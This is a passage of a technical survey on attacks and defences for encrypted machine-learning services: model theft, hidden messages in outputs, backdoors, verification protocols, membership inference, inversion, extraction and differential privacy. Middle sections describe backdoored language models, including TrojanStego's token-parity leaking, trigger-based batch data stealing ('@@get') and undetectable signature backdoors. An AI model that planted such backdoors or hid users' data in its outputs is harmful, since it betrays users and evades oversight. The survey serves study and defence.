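After Xue and colleagues also trained the model to tolerate noise, the defence stopped 91.9% of attempts to get a particular wrong answer and 63.4% of attempts to get any wrong answer. The model classified 74.6% of normal photographs correctly, slightly more than with earlier noise defences. Adding noise requires little extra computation, but it doesn't protect the weights from the attack in *Muse*.

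The success rates also depend on a query limit, which was 300 per photograph when attackers sought a particular wrong answer. Attackers who sent each version three times and averaged the scores reduced the defence's success to 83.5%. With five repetitions, they had too few queries left to search effectively. Without a limit, they could remove most of the noise by averaging.

Xue and colleagues suggest noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, which raised the success rate back to 90.7%. It is unclear why this works, because a constant shift should cancel out when the attacker compares two scores.

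### Taking the model through the encrypted result

Multi-key homomorphic encryption lets a provider run its model on another company's server without revealing the weights. The client encrypts its data and the provider encrypts the weights, each under its own key, and the server computes a result that can be decrypted only with both keys. The provider applies its key first, and the client completes the decryption.

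*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the "Silver Platter" attack, in which the server and a dishonest client use this procedure to steal the model. The server returns the encrypted weights instead of the result. The provider sees only a ciphertext and applies its key as usual, and the client then decrypts the weights. If a ciphertext holds 1,024 numbers, 32 responses are enough to steal a model with 32,768 parameters.

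The provider could decrypt the result to check it, but would then see the client's private answer. SONNI uses hidden tests instead:

1. The provider adds secret test values to the client's encrypted list and shuffles the entries.
2. The server applies the model to the client's entries and a secret test function to the others, without knowing which are which.
3. The provider multiplies every entry of the result by a random number and applies its key to this masked version.
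4. The client completes the decryption and sends back a hash of the masked test results.
5. If the hash is correct, the provider reveals the random numbers, which the client needs to read its answer.

If 32 of the 1,024 entries are tests, a server that inserts 10 weights at once escapes detection 72% of the time. With 128 weights, its chance of escaping falls to about 1%, and with 512 to about 7 in 100 billion. With only two tests, stealing all 32,768 parameters is still practically impossible, but by the same calculation the attackers would have a 50% chance of taking about 350, one at a time, without being detected. Sperling and Kulkarni consider the loss of a very small number of parameters harmless.

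These figures assume that the server has to guess which entries are tests. It may not have to, because the attack on vADDG showed that a server can make its cheating depend on encrypted contents. A colluding client could fill its entries with a recognizable value. The server could then compute an encrypted marker that is 1 for those entries and close to 0 for the tests, and insert weights only where the marker is 1. *SONNI*'s security proof doesn't cover this strategy.

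A failed check also doesn't show whether the server or the client cheated. If the provider blacklisted the server after every failure, a dishonest client could get an honest server excluded by sending a false hash. Sperling and Kulkarni leave this problem open.

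## Can a manipulated model leak inputs or corrupt results?

A provider can build a model that hides facts about the input in its output, or one that gives wrong answers whenever an input carries a secret mark. It can also promise a good model and run one that takes less compute. Encryption alone prevents none of this, although the hidden facts are useless to the provider if only the user sees the output. MOZAIK's threat model excludes manipulated models, so its users have to trust the provider not to manipulate the model.

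### A score with a message in its last digits

Suppose a heartbeat model returns the probability that a beat is normal, and an honest model would return 0.93 for a certain reading. A dishonest provider adds a small calculation that measures the time until the next beat in milliseconds, divides it by a million and adds it to the score. If the time is 412 milliseconds, the model returns

0.93 + 412/1,000,000 = 0.930412

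Rounding this to two decimal places gives the correct score, but someone who knows the code can read the last four digits, 0412, and learn that the patient's heart was beating about 146 times a minute. Four digits can take 10,000 values, so they can carry about 13 bits. MOZAIK's model returns five scores, so one result could carry about 66 bits. That is far too little for a whole reading of 187 numbers, but enough for the patient's age, sex and several signs of disease.

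A manipulated model can hide a message in its ordinary output without adding extra digits. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) describes a model that answers one yes-or-no question openly and another secretly. It multiplies the open answer (1 or 0) by 0.8 and the secret answer by 0.2, then adds them to get 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. A user who treats everything above 0.5 as "yes" always gets the right answer to the open question, and the provider can work out both answers.

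A user who can inspect the model might notice a second calculation of this kind. But a provider can also train an ordinary network to leak, by training it together with a small second network that guesses the secret from the first network's output. The provider rewards the first network both for correct answers and for making the secret easy to guess. Malekzadeh and colleagues did this with a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, using the person's sex as the secret. When the network released only a single probability, a simpler method worked better. It needs no second network and only changes the formula that scores the first one during training. The last row of the table shows the result of this simpler method:

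| Model and output | Smiles detected correctly | Sex guessed correctly from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model, raw scores | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| Manipulated model, raw scores | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| Manipulated model, a single probability | 91.7% | 94.2% |

The honest model's outputs reveal little more than someone could guess from general knowledge about the photographs. The manipulated model is just as accurate at its official task, so an accuracy test would not expose it. Its outputs tend to be less clear-cut than an honest model's, but the provider can reduce this difference during training. When the researchers trained a second model to imitate a manipulated model's answers, the second model's outputs also revealed a person's sex 91.6% of the time.

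### Who can read the message?

Malekzadeh and colleagues list encrypted inference among the settings where their attack works, but assume that the provider sees the outputs. In MOZAIK, only the patient's browser decrypts the scores, so the digits 0412 reach only the patient. The provider learns nothing, however it built the model.

This changes once the exact scores reach the provider. An app might report them for quality control, or the patient might quote them in a complaint. A cardiologist who receives the scores can't read the hidden message without the code, but can pass it on by storing the scores in a system that the provider runs. In other services, the provider needs the result. For example, an insurer may analyze an encrypted video of a customer and receive only the probability of fraud, but that number can also encode a second fact about the customer.

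The user's software can limit the damage by sharing only the predicted class. A choice among five classes carries at most 2.3 bits, and the provider can use them for a message only by making the model sometimes give a wrong answer. Rounding the result also helps, and the noise that protects a CKKS key can have the same effect. A result with eight binary digits of precision is precise only to about 0.004, which wipes out the digits 0412 but not the difference between 0.8 and 1.

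Text is harder to clean. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide part of a prompt in the wording of the answer. A language model picks each token from a numbered vocabulary. The manipulated model picks an even-numbered token to send a 0 and an odd-numbered token to send a 1, so 32 tokens can carry four letters. The attacker publishes the model, waits for a company to use it on confidential documents, and reads the secret from the emails or reports the company sends out. Running the model under encryption would not help, since the company itself decrypts the text before sending it out.

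An 8-billion-parameter Llama model sent new four-letter secrets without error 87% of the time when the rest of the prompt was familiar from training, and 56% of the time when it was not. In a test by Meier and colleagues, three annotators who knew what to look for classified about 80% of individual texts correctly by majority vote, helped by odd spelling and capital letters. This only partly supports the paper's claim that the outputs can evade human detection. An employee who suspects nothing would probably notice less.

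The finished model is an output of training, so it can leak the training data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) built *Citadel*, which trains a company's secret model on several hospitals' data inside protected hardware. They concede that the company could design its model to retain the data. They suggest either sending the finished model straight to another protected machine, so that the company never sees its weights, or having a neutral authority inspect the design.

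### A model that mixes up its users

Services often process several users' requests in one batch because graphics processors work faster that way. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, May 2025) showed that a few operations added to a model's architecture, the list of steps it carries out, can move data from one user's place in the batch to another's. The attack can work without changing the trained weights.

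The attacker is an ordinary user who starts a prompt with a trigger such as "@@get". An added operation in the first layer sums some stored values and compares the sum with a constant that corresponds to this trigger. If the two are equal, the model copies another user's answer into the attacker's place. A second trigger, "@@set", sends the attacker's chosen answer to the other user. Both attacks always work once the trigger is detected.

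A third trigger lets the attacker steer another user's answer in a chosen direction. For instance, the attacker can make the model repeat the user's question, which also exposes the input. For three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded in 88 to 100% of attempts when the attacker picked the best layer. The attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person would be hard.

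Küchler and colleagues warn that the attack may also work despite MPC or TEEs. In both, a single computation processes several users' data, as secret shares in MPC or unencrypted inside a TEE, and follows whatever steps the model specifies. Encrypting each answer for its recipient afterwards doesn't help, because the model has already assigned the wrong answer to that recipient.

Homomorphic encryption prevents the theft if every user has a separate key. Suppose the victim's key in the toy scheme is 4, and the model copies the victim's ciphertext (200, 1) to an attacker whose key is 7. The victim would compute 1 − 800 = −799, which is 201 modulo 1000, and read a 2. The attacker computes 1 − 1400 = −1399, which is 601 modulo 1000, and reads a meaningless 6. There is no such protection when users share a key, as in the example of hospitals pooling their records. Separate keys don't guarantee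 a correct answer, because the server can encrypt a false one under the victim's public key.

Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that reliably tests for this kind of backdoor. It gives each user's input a number and follows the numbers through every step of the model. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. An output marked (2, 2) depends only on user 2, while (1, 2) reveals a leak. The program proved 361 of 1,680 published model files safe for the input sizes it checked, and found leaks in 269. Those leaks were accidental and came from a compression step that looks for the smallest and largest number in the whole batch. The test was inconclusive for the other 1,050 files because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation. No check took longer than 30 minutes, so providers have little reason to skip it.

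### Wrong answers on command

A backdoor can also change a model's answer to the attacker's own input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which insignificant digits to change in their applications to get them approved.

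The researchers proved that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, under assumptions that depend on what the person searching for them can see. The first theorem applies when the bank can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model checks whether the insignificant digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest, and reverses its answer if they are. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input that the backdoor affects. The theorem assumes only that secure signatures exist, and it applies to any model.

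The provider of an encrypted service usually keeps its weights secret, so users are in the same position as the bank. Common signatures take 512 bits, and a heart reading has room for 561 if three insignificant bits are used in each of its 187 numbers. The attacker would have to alter the reading before it is encrypted, for instance through the sensor's software. Checking a signature under FHE would take so much computation that the delay might reveal the backdoor, but inside a TEE the check would take almost no time.

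Someone who can read the model's architecture could find the signature check. The second theorem therefore covers a searcher who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and manipulates only the random numbers it starts from. Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a variant of learning with errors, the kind of problem that FHE relies on. This proof applies to a simple type of model called random Fourier features. A similar proof for networks with one hidden layer relies on a different problem, called planted clique. Neither proof covers the deep networks in common use.

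### Later attacks and remedies

Later work has brought the theorems closer to practice. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hide the signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels, and a separate checker beside the unchanged network replaces the network's answer if the signature is valid. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models and to networks whose code the provider has deliberately made unreadable.

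*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) plants backdoors in the weights of standard image networks. On a common set of small photographs, they worked in 93.5 to 99.6% of attempts. The paper proves that detection is infeasible even with full access to the weights, assuming a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. But the backdoors reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer who had a clean model for comparison might notice.

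*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removes the assumption about the searcher's computing power for a large class of deep networks. It shows that the honest and manipulated models are close in total variation distance. If this distance is d, even the best possible test identifies which of the two it was given with probability at most (1 + d)/2, which is little better than guessing at random when d is small. The backdoor has a different effect, though, as it lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Nobody else can feasibly do this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

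A customer might still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered two ways to do this. The first is to continue training the model for a while, but they showed that signature backdoors can survive this. The second is to add random noise to each input before passing it to the model. That works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change.

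*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that backdoors can be removed in some cases. It defines a "global mitigator", which produces a clean replacement for the whole model, and a "local mitigator", which produces a clean answer for one input. Both need only query access to the suspicious model and correctly labelled examples. A user of an encrypted service could in principle run a local mitigator, but would have to pay for the extra encrypted queries.

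### Encryption hides the evidence

A service that receives unencrypted inputs can store them and search them for triggers after something goes wrong. If 50 approved loan applications all contain the same odd pattern, an investigator can find it. An operator that holds only ciphertexts can't search for such patterns or see that the model's decision on an application changed after a tiny edit. The operator may itself be the victim, since a company that downloaded a manipulated model from the internet and ran it on encrypted inputs couldn't watch for misuse.

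The same difficulty arises in training. In federated learning, several hospitals train copies of a model on their own patients' data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. Suppose four hospitals send changes to one weight of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 9.3. The average is 2.5, and a server that receives the numbers unencrypted would flag the fourth. If the hospitals encrypt them, the server calculates the same average from four ciphertexts that all look random. A hospital that sabotages the model or unknowingly trains on bad data therefore escapes notice.

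*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a partial remedy. Training takes place entirely under homomorphic encryption. From time to time, the participants copy the averaged model, add random noise to the copy to protect the training data, and release it for inspection. Training then continues on the encrypted original, without the noise.

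In a test on handwritten characters, their method ended with a test loss (a measure of error) of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for a system that adds noise in every round. Its estimated privacy loss was also lower, at 4.32 compared with 7.26. The privacy figures are estimates from simulated attacks, not proven limits, and more frequent inspections weaken privacy.

The inspectors can see that the model is getting worse and stop the training. But they see only the average, so they can't tell which hospital is responsible. A good backdoor would also pass the inspection, because it hardly changes the model's performance on ordinary test data.

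### A cheaper model in place of the promised one

A provider can save money by promising a large model and running a small one, which requires no hidden message or trigger. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) lets the client test for this by combining hidden tests with repeated queries, as in vADDG. The tests are public examples with known answers, and the client accepts the results only if the model is accurate enough on them.

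With two copies each of two queries and two public examples, the server receives six inputs that it can't tell apart. To falsify one query without being caught, it has to change exactly the two copies of that query. There are 15 possible pairs, and two of them would work, so its chance is 2 in 15. In general, a server that falsifies i of R queries succeeds with probability

C(R, i) / C(R·B + T, i·B)

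where B is the number of copies, T is the number of public examples, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With 32 queries, eight copies of each and eight public examples, the chance is at most about one in 16 trillion. The server runs the model 264 times for 32 answers, or 8.25 times per answer.

The formula applies to a server that cheats on some inputs and processes the rest correctly. If the server runs a model that needs less computation on every input, the copies all agree, and only the public examples can reveal the substitution. Eight examples are too few to distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore let the client set a minimum number of public examples. Large batches make this practical because they spread the overhead over many queries.

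*Fusion* needed no heavy cryptography beyond an existing protocol for semi-honest parties. It was 48 times as fast as an earlier protocol that protects against malicious parties and used about a thirtieth of the communication. With ResNet50, a standard image classifier, it took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication over a simulated long-distance network.

### Correct answers from a server that steals the inputs

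*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a serious weakness in this approach. A malicious server can deviate from the semi-honest protocol to steal the client's inputs and still return correct answers, so the server passes every test.

The first example uses a garbled circuit, an encrypted calculation that one party prepares and the other runs without seeing the values. The server prepares a circuit for a non-linear step of the network. If the true value after this step is 5, the client picks a random number, say 30, and keeps it as its own share. The server should receive only the difference, −25, from which it learns nothing about the true value. But a dishonest server can prepare a circuit that always uses 0 in place of the client's random number, so that the server receives the true value, 5.

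The client's share is now wrong, which would normally spoil the result. To prevent this, the server computes the rest of the network on the values it has stolen. In the last layer, it sets all the weights to zero, which cancels the client's share, and adds the correct answer to its own share. The client receives the same answer an honest server would have given. *Fusion*'s security proof doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the underlying protocol is private.

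*Conan* therefore checks both the model and the protocol. The server first commits to its weights with tags similar to those that catch cheating MPC servers. Suppose the calculation runs modulo 101, one weight is 5, and the client secretly holds the numbers 40 and 17. The server receives the tag 40 + 17·5 = 125, which is 24 modulo 101. To replace the weight with 6, it would need the tag 41, which it can't calculate without knowing the 17. (*Conan* uses 44-bit numbers, so guessing is hopeless.)

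The server then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy on test data the client chose. The client should reveal these data only after the server commits, or the server could train a model to do well on them. In later queries, the client checks that the server uses the committed weights and computes every step correctly.

On a simulated long-distance network, one *Conan* query took 11.4 seconds for a small model that recognizes handwritten digits and 75.7 seconds for a seven-layer model that classifies photographs. The commitment and accuracy check took less than 75 seconds for a single input. The client runs this check only once per model, but a test set large enough to measure accuracy would take longer. *Conan* was 17 to 67 times as fast as a general protocol that protects both sides against cheating. However, *Conan* assumes that the client is semi-honest,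 so a client that deviates from the protocol might still attack the model.

### Auditing a sample of the work

Proofs are still too slow for large language models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a proof system that adds up to 15 minutes for each token from a model with 13 billion parameters. Their own scheme from March 2026, called AFTune, replaces the proof with an audit:

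1. The provider publishes a hash of the original model.
2. While it trains or runs the model, it saves the values that pass between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the client.
3. The client later picks some blocks at random.
4. A TEE recalculates these blocks and compares the results with the saved values.

The model's weights never leave the provider, and the TEE needs to hold only one block at a time. Recording the evidence made training 11 to 36% slower for two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

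An audit catches big changes more easily than small ones. If a provider replaces every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model for a single training step and the client checks a fifth of the blocks, Jin and colleagues calculate an 87% chance of detection with four layers per block and 98% with two. If the provider changes only 10% of the parameters, checking half of the blocks gives a 50% chance with four layers per block and 75% with two. If a single answer comes from an entirely different model, recalculating any one block should be enough to detect the substitution.

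The TEE's results never match the provider's exactly, because different processors round differently. Many services use 16-bit numbers to save time, which makes these differences large enough for a provider to hide a harmful change to an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for auditing answers.

AFTune doesn't encrypt the client's data, so the provider can read every question. A similar audit of an FHE service would avoid the rounding problem, since operations on ciphertexts use whole numbers and give the same result on every machine. But the TEE would have to repeat slow homomorphic operations.

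### What a proof of correct execution excludes

A proof that the server ran the committed model rules out swapping the model later or tampering with individual answers. *Conan*'s accuracy test adds protection against a model that was poor from the start.

Neither the proof nor the accuracy test rules out hidden messages or triggers. If the committed model outputs 0.930412, that is the correct result, and the server can validly prove it even if the digits encode a hidden message. The server can also prove that a loan approval is correct when the model granted it because of a signature in the last digits. Mixing up users within a batch also counts as correct execution if the committed architecture prescribes it, but in that case the client can also demand the check by Küchler and colleagues.

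To rule out a planted trigger, the proof would have to cover training too. Proving that the provider followed the training method is not enough, because the second backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues can be planted while following it exactly. The client must also supply the random numbers used in training, several servers that are not all dishonest must generate them jointly, or the provider must prove that it drew them honestly. This works when the client specifies the training method and only rents the computing power. If the provider also uses its own expertise to decide how to train the model, Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder and leave it open.

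## What do correct outputs reveal about the training data and the model?

A model's correct answers can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data and roughly what the people in one of its classes look like. With enough queries, they can also reveal the model's weights. Encryption cannot prevent this, because an encrypted service gives the recipient the same answers as an unencrypted one. Differential privacy can limit what the answers reveal about the training records, but it requires someone to add noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

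### What the definition of security permits

Cryptographers define the security of a joint computation by comparing it with an imaginary one in which everyone hands their data to a perfectly honest third party. The third party does the calculation alone, gives each participant the agreed result and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if an attacker who takes part in it learns nothing that they could not have learned from the third party's answer.

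To prove this, cryptographers construct a program called a simulator. It receives only the attacker's own input and result, and must imitate all the messages the attacker would see in the real protocol. If the attacker can't tell the imitation from the real messages, the real messages contain nothing useful beyond the result.

*PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) defines the privacy of MPC as a guarantee that each party "learns nothing beyond y", where y is the result. The definition puts no limit on what y reveals. Suppose four hospitals use MPC to count their patients with a rare arrhythmia, and the total is 75. If three of them share their counts of 12, 30 and 8, they can work out that the fourth has 25. The protocol is still secure, because an honest third party would also have announced 75. Kanpak and colleagues warn of the same problem with jointly trained models. If the published model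 is an average with known weights, all the participants but one can together subtract their own contributions and recover the remaining participant's.

*A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to model theft. The predictions a service reveals contain the same information whether or not it uses FHE or MPC, so an attacker could copy the model in the same way, only more slowly.

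### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* that the answer can reveal a diagnosis if all the training records came from cancer patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes, however, that the attacker needs prior knowledge of the person, and that membership alone does not always harm anyone's privacy.

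The attack works because models are often more confident about records they trained on. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced "shadow models", which the attacker trains to learn how the target model behaves. The Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA) is a later, stronger version of the attack.

Suppose the record is a ventricular heartbeat. The attacker trains 256 shadow models, half with this heartbeat and half without it, and notes the probability p that each gives to the correct class. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. If models that trained on the heartbeat typically give 0.99 and the others 0.90, the two curves are centred at 4.6 and 2.2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the target model is about 18 times as likely to give 0.99 if it trained on the heartbeat as if it did not.

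Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how much the attack depends on overfitting, which means that a model fits its training records much better than new ones. They trained classifiers on a standard set of small photographs and allowed the attack to mistake one outsider in 1,000 for a member:

| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Members found |
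|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Better training therefore made the attack much weaker and the model more accurate. The attacker's accusations also become less reliable when few people are members. If 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the training data, an attack with the rates in the middle row would correctly identify 27 of them and wrongly accuse 99 other people. A stricter threshold helps, but only about two thirds of the accusations were then correct on average when 1% of the people were members.

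Small medical datasets can be more exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on encoders, which turn a heart recording into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Four types of encoder were trained on each of five public collections. The attacker submitted up to 2,000 ten-second windows from one person and saw one score for each, such as how well the encoder filled in a masked part of the signal. The attacker then averaged the 50 highest scores, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%.

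In one small collection, the attack found up to 80% of the members. In SHAREE, a larger collection from people with high blood pressure, it found 14% with one type of encoder and none with the other three. When the service returned the encoder's whole list of numbers, an attacker who already knew some members found all the others in two collections, with two types of encoder. The outsiders came from other collections, so the attack may have partly recognized the recording equipment rather than the person. The rates for the smallest collections seem to depend on only a few people.

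Membership inference is harder on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test LiRA (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). With typical training, LiRA scored a random training example higher than a random example from outside the training set less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

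Attacks on small models require little money or skill. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a written description of four security tests for clinical models, including membership inference with shadow models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs without human help, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively.

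If a service returns only a label, the attacker can't see the probability that LiRA uses, but can still try to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attacker changes the record in small steps and counts how many it takes to flip the label. Training records tend to need more steps. This method takes many queries per record instead of one or a few.

### Reconstructing a face or a palm print

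In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a record they don't have. Fredrikson and colleagues first did this by inferring patients' genetic markers from a drug-dosing model. They later recovered recognizable faces from the confidence scores of a face-recognition model.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, attacked models that recognize 530 people by their faces, 50 by their palms and 150 by their irises. The attacker has an image generator, trained on pictures of other people, that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. To reconstruct a person, the attacker sends generated pictures to the model and searches for a list that raises the model's score for that person. The search may take up to 10,000 steps per person.

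A different attack uses only labels. It sends many variations of a picture and moves away from those that the model assigns to somebody else. It had 100,000 queries for each person. An attack succeeded if both the target model and a separate recognition model identified the picture as the right person:

| Model | Success with scores | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 58% | 52% |
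| Palms | 54% | 20% |
| Irises | 91% | 66% |

Hiding the scores therefore helped a lot with palms but little with faces. Reducing the model's numerical precision also had uneven results. With 4-bit numbers, the success rate of attacks that used the scores fell from 54% to 26% for palms, though the model's accuracy also fell, from 99.0% to 96.6%. For irises, the success rate fell only from 91% to 87%.

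The success rates probably overstate how much the pictures reveal. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined pictures that earlier attacks had produced but that did not resemble the person. In three tests, a separate recognition model accepted 74 to 98% of them as that person, compared with less than 1% of randomly chosen photographs of other people. The attack searches for anything that raises the score, including patterns that recognition models match to the person but that are meaningless to a human. Liu and Zhu's test also relies on a second recognition model, so it could make the same mistake.

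Inversion is most dangerous when each class represents one person. MOZAIK's classes are types of heartbeat, so a successful attack would probably produce a typical ventricular beat rather than one patient's recording, and anyone can find a typical beat in a textbook.

### Copying the model with ordinary queries

Model extraction gives the attacker a working copy of the model. In the simplest case, the model computes a score by multiplying each of p features by a weight and adding the products. Each score gives the attacker one equation in the weights, and p suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all the weights, as *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) explains. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial prediction services in 2016.

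The method also works on the last layer of a large network if the attacker can calculate the features that enter it. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the rest of the network is public and the last layer takes 768 features, so an attacker could calculate its weights and constants from 769 answers that include scores. The system therefore returns only labels, which raises the number of queries needed to between 12,000 and 200,000. At 56 seconds per query, the fastest time they report, 769 queries would take 12 hours and 12,000 would take almost eight days.

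Extracting a deep network from labels alone is harder still. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did it for small networks that use ReLU. The boundary between two labels in such a network consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker changes inputs little by little and watches the label to find these bends.
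2. It works out which bends belong to the same neuron. Together, they determine the neuron's weights up to a common factor, which may be positive or negative.
3. It determines the sign of this factor by calculation, usually from about 50 bends and without further queries.
4. It repeats the procedure for the next layer.

Ito and colleagues extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on small images of digits or clothes. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random numbers rather than real images. The attacker has to know the network's architecture and be free to submit any input, and the service has to calculate precisely.

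The attack may not yet work on larger networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that a single neuron that almost never switches off can block it, and that finding inputs that switch the neuron off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. MOZAIK's FHE version might also resist this particular attack, because it replaces the activation functions with smooth polynomials, which produce no sharp bends.

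A copy of the model saves the attacker the price of further queries. It also makes membership inference and model inversion easier, because the attacker can run them on the copy without a query limit.

### When the provider cannot see the queries

A provider that can read its customers' queries may notice these attacks. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists strict rate limits, coarse answers and monitoring for unusual queries as obstacles to extraction. One warning system described in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* compares the distances between a customer's queries with the pattern for honest customers. An attacker who sends many tiny variations of one input would stand out.

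With FHE, the server could calculate these distances only under encryption, and the attacker holds the key needed to read them. MPC allows more monitoring, since the servers could jointly calculate whether to raise a warning and reveal only that result. In a TEE, the agreed program could run the ordinary check on the unencrypted queries.

An FHE provider can still count queries, charge for them and limit each customer's total, as Kanpak and colleagues do. These limits are most useful against attacks that need many thousands of queries. They do little against LiRA, which needs only one or a few queries to the target model per record. An attacker can also get around them by using several accounts.

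### What differential privacy guarantees

Query limits and coarse answers make attacks harder without ruling them out. Differential privacy (DP) gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single person's contribution to the training data. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set V of possible results:

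Pr[M(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ V] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the person's record and D′ not contain it, and let V be all the results that lead the attacker to say "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

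true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| ε | Largest share of members an attack can find |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | no useful limit |

For ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 2,981%, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%. Exchanging D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%. Jebreel and Sánchez call ε meaningful if it is at most 1.

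The limit holds for any attacker, whatever they know and however many shadow models they train. Researchers also test models by working backwards from an attack's results to a minimum ε. If an attack finds 10.3% of the members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as LiRA did in the original setup, ε must be at least 4.6 (again with δ = 0).

A stated ε may apply to a single record rather than to a person. The face-recognition model that Liu and Zhu attacked was trained on about 64 photographs per person. If training guaranteed ε = 1 for each photograph, the guarantee for all of one person's photographs would be about ε = 64, which is worthless. The same problem arises when a heart patient contributes thousands of readings, so a useful guarantee has to cover everything a patient contributes.

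Differential privacy also isn't designed to stop model extraction, because it protects the people whose data trained the model rather than the provider's investment. But if the model is differentially private, a copy reveals no more about those people than the original does, because the guarantee still holds after any later processing.

### Who adds the noise?

The error in a CKKS ciphertext is much too small to provide differential privacy, so someone has to add noise on purpose. When several organizations train a model together, each can add noise to its own contribution before sending it, so that it doesn't have to trust anyone else. But the model then has to learn from noisy contributions in every round.

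To avoid this, Yıldırım and colleagues have the server add the noise under encryption, and only to the copies of the model that the participants decrypt. Noise from the server also hides each participant better. Suppose 100 participants contribute equally to a round, and each adds noise with standard deviation σ. If 99 of them collude, they can subtract their own contributions and noise, so only the last participant's noise, with standard deviation σ, hides that participant's contribution. If the server instead adds the same total amount of noise, the colluding participants know none of it, so the last contribution is hidden by noise with standard deviation 10σ.

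This makes the server a trusted party again, although it never sees the model. It has to draw the noise honestly and keep it secret, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it from the released model. Yıldırım and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the server follows the protocol and does not collude. If several servers each added the full amount of noise, the records would be protected as long as one server was honest, but the model would be less accurate.

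Noise can be added to each answer instead of the model. In *PRICURE*, several providers run their models with MPC, and a trusted aggregator combines the answers and adds noise before sending the result to the client. This reduced the accuracy of membership inference by up to 9% on intensive care records. But the privacy losses from each answer add up. If every answer has ε = 0.1, 100 answers together have ε = 10. When the noise is in the released model, the client can ask any number of questions without further loss of privacy.

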